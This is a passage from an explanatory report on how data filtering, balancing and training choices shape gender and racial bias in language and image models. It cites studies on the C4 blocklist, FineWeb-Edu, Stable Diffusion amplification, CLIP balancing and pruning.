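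More recent tests of the same list show a skew by gender. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) collected web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's blocklist flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates would be far lower in ordinary text, because every sentence in the comparison had already set off a filter. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This is not a general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

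### Selecting text for quality

Other filters select good text instead of screening for bad words. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts, such as Wikipedia and books, from random web pages. Pages that resembled the reference texts scored higher and were more likely to stay in the data.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from more urban, wealthier and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. Other things being equal, the average score rose by one percentage point when the urban share of the county's population was 14 points higher, or when local homes were worth twice as much. Together, the school and area characteristics explained only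 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had a larger effect. An opinion piece entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The filter did not distinguish reliable news sources from unreliable ones, so its "quality" score was closer to a measure of resemblance to the reference texts. Gururangan and colleagues measured scores rather than removals, and the number of rural articles a developer would lose depends on the cut-off.

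Some newer filters are much stricter. FineWeb-Edu contains only the pages that a classifier rated as educational in FineWeb, a very large web corpus. The classifier learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3 model (*SmolLM2*, 2025). The developers of the open language model Apertus used two versions of FineWeb-Edu, which keep roughly 10% and 33% of FineWeb (*Apertus*, 2025). Deas and colleagues labelled about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. Discarding pages at random would have left that share unchanged, but this filter cut it about thirtyfold. They also tested 16 automated filters on a separate web corpus, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

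Using FineWeb-Edu involves a trade-off. In tests reported in *SmolLM2*, it produced better scores on academic questions than DCLM, a more conversational dataset, but worse scores on common-sense questions. The developers mixed the two. Filters can also mistakenly discard pages in languages with little text online, because the software that identifies a page's language is unreliable for those languages, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

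Quality filters and blocklists can also push the balance of men and women in opposite directions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from August 2024 and counted mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in Wikidata, a public database. Three of the filters removed the following shares of mentions ("post-colonial" is the study's term for people of non-Western origin, including minorities such as African Americans):

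| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The blocklist would lower that to 21.2%, while the filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that were popular on Reddit, would raise it to 24.7%. The blocklist removes mentions of women at a higher rate, but it removes so little text that the balance barely changes. The losses are concentrated among certain women, and "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. The OpenWebText filter raises women's share without making the text safer, since it kept 69% of the sentences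 that other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

### Counting before and after

In fairness to data audits, they uncovered nearly all of these skews. OpenAI counted a handful of words across hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes. The counts confirmed the problem on a large scale and gave the company a way to check that the weights had worked. An audit of the filtered data alone would have shown how often "woman" appeared, but not that the filters had made it rarer. Developers may therefore only need to audit the data both before and after filtering.

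However, OpenAI started counting words because it had already seen the two models produce different images of CEOs. The company chose the words by hand, and without those images, a modest fall in the frequency of "woman" might not have worried anyone. Training a second model for comparison costs far more than counting words, so developers are unlikely to do it for every filter. A sensible compromise would be to count words before and after each filter, and train paired models only for filters that remove a lot of data or remove much more of one group than another.

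Outsiders can seldom check what a filter removed. Dodge and colleagues note that recreating the C4 dataset costs thousands of dollars even with the developers' scripts, so they published versions with and without the blocklist. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to release their filtering code or its results. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" that remove harmful or low-quality content.

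It is also unclear how much these losses affect the finished models. OpenAI trained otherwise identical models with and without its filters, but the other audits mostly measured only the data, and a filter's effect can vary with how a developer trains the model. C4's blocklist may well have made T5 worse at understanding African American English, as Dodge and colleagues expect, but we cannot tell how much worse from the 42% removal rate.

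## When outputs are more skewed than the training data

OpenAI's pictures of CEOs were almost all of men, possibly because the model exaggerated a small change in its training data. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's outputs are more skewed than comparable training data. Measuring it requires deciding which training data are comparable, and in the best-studied case that decision accounts for most of the measured amplification.

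### Women, men and cooking

The idea goes back to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They used imSitu, a set of web photographs with labels for the activity in each picture and for who is doing it. For each of 212 activities, they compared the share of men in the training labels with the share in a trained model's labels for new photographs. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the model's labels, so the ratio of women to men rose from about two to one to about five to one. (The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68% for cooking, but these are the gaps between the women's share and the men's.)

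Cooking was an extreme case. Skew increased by five percentage points on average, and fewer than half of the activities showed any increase. The average increase was larger, at 7.2 points, for activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the people. A similar model that labelled objects in COCO, another photograph collection, increased skew by 3.6 points on average.

In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky criticised this measure for mixing different kinds of error. A model might label a man at a stove as a woman, or a woman who is doing something else as cooking. Both mistakes raise women's share of the people labelled as cooking, but a developer would fix them differently. The measure also ignores how many men and women the dataset contains overall. If men were 70% of the people in a dataset, an object that appeared with men 60% of the time would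 still count as biased towards men. Their replacement is also flawed, according to *DPA* (2024), because it is zero on a balanced dataset however skewed the model is.

### Why a model might exaggerate

A model trained to fit its data can produce outputs more skewed than that data simply by always choosing the most likely answer, as with PULSE's blurred cats. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a dataset of female healthcare workers with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. Always choosing the most likely label makes every woman a nurse, while choosing labels at random in proportion to the data keeps the share of nurses at two-thirds.

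A model is most accurate when it always predicts the most likely label. If two-thirds of the people in a dataset are nurses, a model that labels everyone a nurse is right 67% of the time, while one that assigns labels at random in the same proportions as the data is right only 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). A developer who chooses the more accurate model will therefore choose the one with more skewed outputs.

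The example suggests that amplification should be worst where a picture gives little evidence about the answer. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues ran controlled tests with artificial biases and found that amplification occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the model had to classify. If someone's gender is obvious and their activity is not, gender is the best clue the model has to the activity.

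Developers can remove some of the excess without changing the training data. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their model's scores to bring the gender proportions in its predictions across the whole test set closer to those in the training data. An audit of imSitu would have given the same result before and after this adjustment, yet amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. Accuracy on activities fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%.

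### The engineer in Stable Diffusion

Image generators have a less obvious reason to amplify bias, because they start from random noise and produce a different picture each time instead of a single best answer. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion amplifies it anyway. They generated 500 pictures for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, they also sampled 500 training examples from LAION-5B whose captions mentioned it. They kept only pictures with a single face and used CLIP to label each person as a woman or a man, dropping pictures where CLIP was less than 90% confident.

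They measured amplification in percentage points:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. A is G's distance from 50% minus T's distance from 50%, so it is positive when the outputs are more skewed than the training data. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

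However, more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts left out. Captions stated it more often when that gender was unusual for the job: they gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. If 20 of 100 mechanics in a dataset were women, removing every caption that states a gender would leave about 6 women and 56 men, and women's share would fall from 20% to about 10%.

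The prompts state no gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that also state no gender. Women were 40% of the engineers in images whose captions stated a gender and 10% in images whose captions did not. Compared with that second group, A is 40 − 40, or zero.

Captions and prompts also differed in subject. The "presidents" in LAION included the heads of a business association and of a basketball team's operations, while Stable Diffusion mostly drew heads of state. To reduce this mismatch, the team used a language model to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. The table gives the average amplification, in percentage points, for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

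| Training captions used | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt | "Smiling" prompt | "At work" prompt | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| No stated gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
| Closest, with no stated gender | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

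The fairest comparison removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification, and version 1.5 gave similar results. The remaining amplification was too small to distinguish from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the other two.

The team then used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the problem, because a caption like "female mechanic" largely determines the gender shown in the image. For captions with no stated gender, average amplification was 2.05 points, which is still low.

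The averages leave out some distortions because Seshadri and colleagues excluded any occupation whose majority gender differed between the data and the outputs. A job that was 55% women in the data and 20% in the outputs would not count. This exclusion also means the four rows may cover slightly different sets of occupations. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode prompts, and CLIP's training data are not public, so the team could not tell how much of the remaining skew comes from those data.

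*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the engineer figures of 25% and 10% as its example of amplification, without mentioning the captions.

### Choosing the right part of the data

The pictures are still skewed, and someone who asks for an engineer gets a woman only one time in ten. But the cause of the skew affects the remedy. If the model learned what an engineer looks like from captions that don't state gender, adding pictures captioned "female engineer" might do little for a user who just types "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people write.

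It also makes an auditor's job harder. Women make up 10%, 25% or 40% of the engineers in LAION, depending on which captions the auditor counts, and only the 10% figure matches the output. To choose the right figure, the auditor has to know what users will ask for. Even small changes in wording matter, since "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A company with records of its users' prompts could choose well, but an outsider, or anyone auditing the data before release, has to guess.

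This is more an argument for better audits than against auditing, because counting the right captions greatly narrowed the gap between the data and the outputs. It is also compatible with the high R-squared that Girrbach and colleagues found, because an overall shift towards men would not lower R-squared. The 8.5-point gap between Dolma and OLMo's outputs may likewise come partly from comparing long web documents with short prompts.

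### Settings that change the skew

Even the right captions aren't enough to predict how skewed a model's outputs will be, because that also depends on how someone runs the model. Stable Diffusion makes a picture by removing noise over a series of steps. At each step it makes one prediction that uses the prompt and one that ignores it, then pushes the picture further in the direction of the difference. Users control the strength of this push with a setting called the guidance scale. Stronger guidance produces pictures that match the prompt better but vary less.

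In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained generators on datasets with a known skew, such as handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit 90% of the time. The models amplified the skew when run with strong guidance or many steps, but the same models' outputs could be less skewed than the data with weak guidance or few steps.

Roos and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they increased the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three-quarters. Picture quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so a user could have used fewer steps and still got good pictures, with somewhat more women. They did not calculate the share of men among lawyers in LAION, so this result shows that the skew changes with the number of steps, but not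 whether it exceeds the skew in the data.

### Training on a model's own output

People post AI-generated text and pictures on the web, where developers may collect them to train the next model. If each model adds a little skew, the skew could build up. Taori and Hashimoto simulated this with imSitu. They trained the first model on 20,000 human-labelled pictures. In each round they added 5,000 more, 80% of them labelled by the latest model, and trained a new one. Across a group of activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, or 95% when humans labelled half of the new pictures. Most of the increase from 70% came from the first model, before any feedback.

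They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the total excess is at most the first model's excess multiplied by the ratio of all new examples to human-labelled ones. When a model labels 80% of the new examples, that ratio is five, so a model that starts one point too high can end up at most five points too high. For imSitu, where the first model was 20 points too high, the limit is 100 points, which is too high to rule anything out.

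The way a model picks its answers also affects how skewed they are. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained the language model GPT-2 on its own completions and used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with a method that searches for the most likely text. Quotation marks are not a social bias, but the result fits the explanation based on nurses and doctors.

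*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) measured gender bias in a small language model trained repeatedly on its own output. In each of five rounds, the model was given the first 30 tokens of human-written biographies from 28 professions, wrote the rest, and was trained on the results. After each round, it had to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The typical gap in accuracy between men and women grew from 13.2 to 19.4 points, and by the fifth round the model recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male ones. With continued training on the human biographies instead, the typical gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points.

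An audit of those synthetic biographies might well have found nothing wrong. Each kept its human-written opening, which would often include a name or pronoun, so the numbers of men and women in each profession probably changed little.

Still, Proskurina and colleagues tested only one small model with one dataset, and they report no repeat runs. Some of the figures are erratic, such as the gap for fashion models, which went from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's between the fourth and fifth rounds. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the overall gap peaked at 18.8 points and then fell to 13.5. By then its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve, so the smaller gap may only mean that the model was breaking down. The experiments are decent evidence that training on synthetic text can widen a gap,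 but not that the gap keeps growing.

Results for images are more mixed. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of about 2.8 million real pictures with ones from Stable Diffusion, then trained CLIP models on the resulting datasets. In one image-search test, the performance gap between age groups widened, but the gap between men and women narrowed. Half of their CLIP results showed no clear trend. They suspect the real pictures were already about as skewed as the generated ones, and that blurry generated faces made gender harder to learn.

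Chen and colleagues tested only one round of replacement, and their choice of prompts may also have led them to underestimate the skew. They used the original captions as prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification under that condition. If people who post AI pictures write vaguer prompts, the pictures they add to the web could be considerably more skewed.

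## Why balanced data can still produce a biased model

Developers can balance a skewed dataset by dropping examples of the more common group, adding examples of the rarer one, or giving some examples more weight. This often helps. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compared deepfake detectors trained on sets of equal size, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos. Detectors trained on a demographically balanced set detected fakes better and had smaller gaps between groups than those trained on unbalanced sets, but the gaps did not close.

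But a developer can balance only what somebody has labelled, and a model learns from everything else in the picture too.

### Children in the kitchen

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) uses pictures of cooking to illustrate the problem. Suppose a dataset shows as many men cooking as women, and many of the cooking pictures also include unlabelled children. A model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men in the dataset as a whole, they act as a proxy for gender, and the model will label too many women as cooking.

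Suppose there are also 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men who are not cooking, and that children appear in 300 of the women's pictures and 100 of the men's. If the model mistakes one in ten pictures with children for cooking, it will wrongly label 30 women and 10 men as cooks. Counting the cooks in the training data would not reveal this problem, because equal numbers of women and men are cooking.

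The developer could label the children and balance them as well, but the same thing could happen with aprons, kitchen tables or the way people stand.

### Measuring how much gender leaks

To test this, Wang and colleagues used COCO and imSitu, the labelled photograph collections from the earlier work on amplification. They first measured how well gender could be predicted from the labels alone. COCO's labels list the objects in each picture, such as a snowboard or a handbag. The team trained a small neural network, called an attacker, to guess from this list whether the picture showed a man or a woman. They used equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. The percentage of correct guesses, called dataset leakage, was 67.72% for COCO.

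They then trained a model to recognise the objects, and another attacker to guess gender from that model's outputs. This attacker's accuracy, called the model leakage, was 70.46%.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the model makes mistakes and random mistakes would hide some of the information about gender. The team therefore flipped the true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's. They measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that counts both missed objects and false alarms. Dataset leakage fell to 60.53%, and the amplification was the difference:

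amplification = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same F1 = 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points

Finally, they removed pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women, and repeated the measurements.

| Training data | Model leakage | Dataset leakage at the same F1 | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, balanced | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
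| imSitu, original | 76.93 | 56.46 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, balanced | 74.83 | 53.20 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' outputs still did. Amplification was slightly higher than before on both datasets.

Balancing did reduce model leakage on COCO by seven points, about a third of the way to the 50% that guessing would achieve. Amplification stayed the same because dataset leakage fell by about as much. On imSitu, model leakage fell by only two points.

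These figures have two limitations. Balancing cut COCO from 22,826 training pictures to 6,156, and a larger balanced set might have given a better result. The attackers also had more information when they guessed from the models, because they received a numerical score for every object, but only a yes or no for each of the dataset's labels. Some of the ten points may come from that difference, although it applies to both the balanced and unbalanced data.

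A more serious limit is that the team started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and balanced only the data for the second stage of training. Any links with gender that the network had learned from ImageNet were already there before the second stage began.

### Training a model to ignore gender

Wang and colleagues had more success with a change to the training method. They trained a second network, called a critic, to guess gender from the recognition model's internal numbers. They also trained the recognition model to label pictures correctly while making the critic's guesses worse. The model's training minimised:

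labelling error − λ × critic's error

λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding gender. With the original, unbalanced data, this adversarial method cut amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points on COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 on imSitu. It lowered F1 by 1.21 and 2.26 points, while balancing had lowered it by about 11 and 6. Combining the two methods reduced amplification to 2.51 and 4.64 points, but F1 was even lower than with balancing alone.

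The team also tried the adjustment by Zhao and colleagues that had cut amplification for COCO objects by almost half on a different measure. It did not reduce amplification measured by leakage (12.85 points before the adjustment, 13.15 after). An attacker could still work out gender from the adjusted outputs.

With a black box covering each person in the COCO images, the model still amplified gender by 5.29 points, so some of the clues to gender must have been elsewhere in the picture.

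### Gender in the rest of the picture

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for those clues. They trained classifiers to separate pictures of people labelled female from pictures of people labelled male, giving the classifiers less and less to go on. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random picture of a woman than to a random picture of a man. Guessing would score 50%. The results for COCO were:

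| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| A list of the labelled objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The picture with the person hidden behind a rectangle | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the person's body | 64.8% |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Meister and colleagues found that a model could predict better than chance whether a photo showed a man or a woman from just three numbers describing its average colour. They think this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. They also ran tests that hid the person or the background, and found similar results when they repeated these tests on data with equal numbers of men and women.

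To remove every trace of gender, a developer would have to remove colours, poses, objects and backgrounds, which a model needs to recognise anything. Meister and colleagues applied the adversarial method to the pictures themselves and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background. Because people take up only about 13% to 18% of the average picture, the method probably removed a larger proportion of the person than of the background, but it still erased about a fifth of the background.

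A clue to gender is not necessarily harmful, and one that predicts gender with an AUC of 58% is weak. Meister and colleagues do not claim that every model will use these clues or that using them will cause harm. They advise developers to measure performance separately for each group and correct the differences, instead of trying to make a model blind to gender.

Some of the clues are themselves stereotypes. The poses that the classifier scored as most male tended to be small and active, such as playing a sport, while the most female ones were larger and still. Image generators produce a similar pattern. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prompted four generators for a man and a woman in the same job, starting from the same random noise. The men tended to be shown doing the job and the women posing for the camera. The difference in posture appeared only when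 the prompt named a job, and it was larger for jobs that few women hold.

A collection of such pictures could have equal numbers of female and male engineers and still teach a model that women do not do the engineering. The study measured generators and not their training data, so it cannot show where the pattern came from. Its proposed remedy does not change the training data. For the first few steps, the generator follows the average of its predictions for "man" and "woman", which settles the layout, and then follows the user's prompt. This reduced the gap in features such as pose, gaze and activity by 79% to 97%, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the gender the user had asked for.

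### Balancing CLIP's data from the start

The largest test of balancing avoids the problem with ImageNet because its models started with random weights. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-caption pairs from WebLI, Google's web dataset.

They wrote an algorithm, M4, that balances both group shares and associations. It gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the example is to stay in the data. Let s be 1 if the example shows a woman and 0 if not, let π be the target share of women, and let y be 1 if the example involves a particular occupation and 0 if not. The weights have to satisfy two conditions:

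average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

The first condition brings women's overall share to the target, and the second does the same within the occupation. If the target is one half and the data have 80 female nurses and 20 male ones, keeping all the men and 20 of the women satisfies the second condition, since 20 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 0. M4 searches for weights that work for every occupation at once, and in this study it discarded about 10% of the examples.

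The team also made a version of the data that balanced proxies, which are objects that might connect gender with occupations. For example, CLIP might link pilots with men even if the data show equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The team asked a language model for such objects and balanced gender across the 42 it suggested, including briefcases, tools and computers.

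The test for representation bias in the finished models used about 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which show people, and checked whether CLIP preferred the label "man" or "woman". A picture of a car gives no reason to prefer either label, so a model without this bias would have no preference on average. The test for association bias used photographs of men and women and compared how strongly CLIP linked each group with each occupation.

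Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias, but the timing mattered more for representation bias. Switching to balanced data for only the last 10% of training sharply reduced representation bias, but it came back if training ended with the original data. Association bias changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, regardless of whether that part came first or last.

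The study does not explain this contrast. One plausible reason is that representation bias is a single overall preference for "man" over "woman", which almost any picture of a person can shift. Association bias consists of many separate links, and correcting each one takes rarer examples, such as pictures of male nurses. Whatever the reason, a developer can correct the overall preference late, but should use balanced data from the beginning to weaken links with occupations.

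Balancing the proxies reduced representation bias further, particularly in models with larger internal representations and more training. This makes sense because the test images are mostly of ordinary things. Once cars and tools are no longer correlated with men in the training data, CLIP should be less likely to match a picture of a car with "man".

However, balancing the proxies as well led to more association bias than balancing gender and occupation alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra conditions compete with the original ones. M4 penalises imbalance but does not have to eliminate it, so when it cannot satisfy every condition, it may leave occupations less balanced in order to balance a proxy such as briefcases. They also warn that if the list of proxies is incomplete, balancing those on it can strengthen the connection between gender and occupation through those left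 out.

The same team then trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on pairs whose captions matched their pictures well. They gave the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which showed, for example, a nurse. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on FairFace, or from a split of about 69:31 to about 65:35. On two other sets of photographs, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5.

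Balancing also slightly improved SigLIP's scores for classifying and finding pictures, so developers have little reason to avoid it. But a 65:35 split is still a strong bias, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but insufficient. They recommend combining it with changes during and after training.

Google DeepMind later used these filters for a model it released publicly. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that representation bias fell from 35.5% in one version of the original SigLIP to 7.3% in its replacement. The older model chose "man" for more than 85% of random pictures. Differences by household income and world region showed little or no improvement. Neither comparison tests links between gender and occupation, the harder problem in the earlier study.

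SigLIP 2 also had other changes to its data and training, so balancing may not account for all of the improvement. More data alone probably would not have produced it. In the study of 100 billion training examples mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues found that training on ten times as much unbalanced data reduced neither representation nor association bias, although it did narrow the accuracy gaps between groups.

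### Swapping men and women in text

A developer can balance text data by adding sentences instead of removing them. In counterfactual augmentation, a program copies each sentence that mentions a man or a woman and reverses the gender in the copy, so "He cooked for the children" also appears as "She cooked for the children". The rest of the sentence stays the same, so this should balance many proxies for gender that nobody thought to label, such as mentions of children. But the program only swaps gendered words on its list, and it can produce sentences such as "He gave birth."

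Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested the effect of balancing data on small language models trained on about 100 million words. Male terms were twice as common as female ones in the original text. Adding sentences to balance them made the text 59% longer, and the model's bias grew much less during training. When the team instead duplicated the same number of random sentences, bias fell only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the balance rather than the extra text. Having a language model rewrite references to gender and race at random worked even better, perhaps because it made the sentences more varied.

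These models were small, and the tests only compared their preferences for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Larger models trained on counterfactual text can still fail such tests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports scores between 55 and 65, where 50 means no preference, for versions of BERT-large and ALBERT-large trained from scratch on such text.

For models that handle both images and text, *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found that counterfactual augmentation reduced the gender gap on one benchmark by 6%. CLIP had more of its bias in the half that processes images, while PaliGemma 2 had more in the half that processes text. Developers who balance only the captions or only the images may therefore miss the larger share of the bias.

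Balancing data word by word may also miss broader biases that a model learns. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied speech translation models, which sometimes have to choose a masculine or feminine form for a term. No model's choices closely matched the form each term had most often in its training data. The models did pick up a broader masculine tendency from the data, which might remain if a developer balanced only a list of individual words.

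### What counts as balanced

Each of these methods requires a choice of target shares. M4 accepts any value for the target, π, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the choice open because the right shares may depend on the context.

How biased a dataset appears can depend heavily on the distribution it is compared with. A set of faces that is 57% white closely matches the US population, which is 57.46% non-Hispanic white in the census figures that *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) uses as a target. That share is about 46 percentage points too high compared with the world population, which *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) puts at around 11% white, and about 43 points too high compared with seven equal groups, as in FairFace.

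Equal shares make sense for a system that has to work well for everyone, such as face recognition, because they give it plenty of examples of small groups. But the resulting mix depends on how the groups are defined. FairFace has separate categories for East, South and Southeast Asian people, who together make up about 43% of a perfectly balanced set. If it combined them into one category, their share would be 20%.

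Population shares suit a different purpose, such as illustrating a typical crowd in a particular country. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares generated pictures with US census figures for people with a given surname, home or job, and acknowledges that this assumes the pictures should match the census. By that standard, Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%.

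Population targets are harder to defend for occupations. If women hold 16% of engineering jobs, a generator that matches the workforce will reproduce the results of past exclusion, while one that shows equal numbers of men and women will misrepresent the current workforce. A children's book publisher might reasonably want equal numbers, but someone illustrating a report on women's employment might want the actual proportions.

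Someone also has to judge which associations a model should keep. Few people would want to remove a model's association between women and pregnancy, but many would want to weaken its association between women and nursing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not say which associations are acceptable, and Meister and colleagues leave developers to decide which gender clues to allow in each context.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) presents a system that lets users choose the demographic mix of generated pictures. For pictures of doctors, they can choose equal shares, regional or global statistics, or their own figures. A language model then rewrites the prompt into versions such as "a doctor with dark skin", and the generator produces pictures that together match the target. Users can also ask for "demographically neutral" pictures, which default to equal shares.

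## One dataset, different models: the effect of training choices

Balancing changes the data a model learns from. Developers also choose how large to make a model, how long to train it and whether to shrink it afterwards. These choices can alter its biases even when the dataset stays the same, so an audit of the data would not detect the difference.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that some model designs do more harm than others, contrary to many researchers' belief that a model "merely reflects" the bias in its dataset. The relevant design choices include how long a model is trained and whether it uses privacy protection, according to FinRegLab's summary of the article. In the article's opening, which Machine Learning Times (2021) reprinted, Hooker also explains why repairing the data cannot fix everything. To resample or reweight a dataset,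 a developer has to know in advance which features cause the bias, and needs labels for every protected group and every proxy. *Bias in the Machine?* points out that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Hooker therefore thinks a better design can be less of a burden than collecting complete data.

The best-known experiments supporting this argument date from 2019 and 2020. They used models that are tiny by current standards, so they are now mostly of historical interest, but they show two of the mechanisms clearly.

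### Compression and rare cases

A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights. Pruning removes the smallest weights so that the model takes up less memory. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) tested how pruning affects rare cases. The researchers trained classifiers to tell whether people in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, were blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%.

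Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the new mistakes were unevenly spread:

| Type of mistake | Before pruning | After pruning | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other men labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.54% |
| Other women labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6.32% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.9% | 8.41% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.8% | 40.30% |

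Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first two rows. They think pruning preserved accuracy on common combinations at the expense of rare ones, such as blond men. But the rate for men started so low that the increase amounts to about five more mistakes per 1,000 men, and the number of blond women the models missed rose sharply too. The overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both men and women.

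Another of their tests better supports the claim about rare cases. The team trained 30 models at each level of pruning and identified the pictures on which pruned and unpruned models disagreed. These pictures disproportionately showed attributes that were rare in the training data, and even the unpruned models were right about them only about half the time. Developers can find such pictures without group labels, which avoids one of Hooker's two conditions.

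### What privacy costs small groups

A model can leak information about the people in its training data. Differentially private training reduces this risk by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. At each step of ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each example, which is a list of changes to the weights that would reduce the error on that example. Private training first shrinks any gradient that exceeds a size limit, S:

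clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, S ÷ size of gradient)

It then adds random noise to the total, to hide what any single example contributed.

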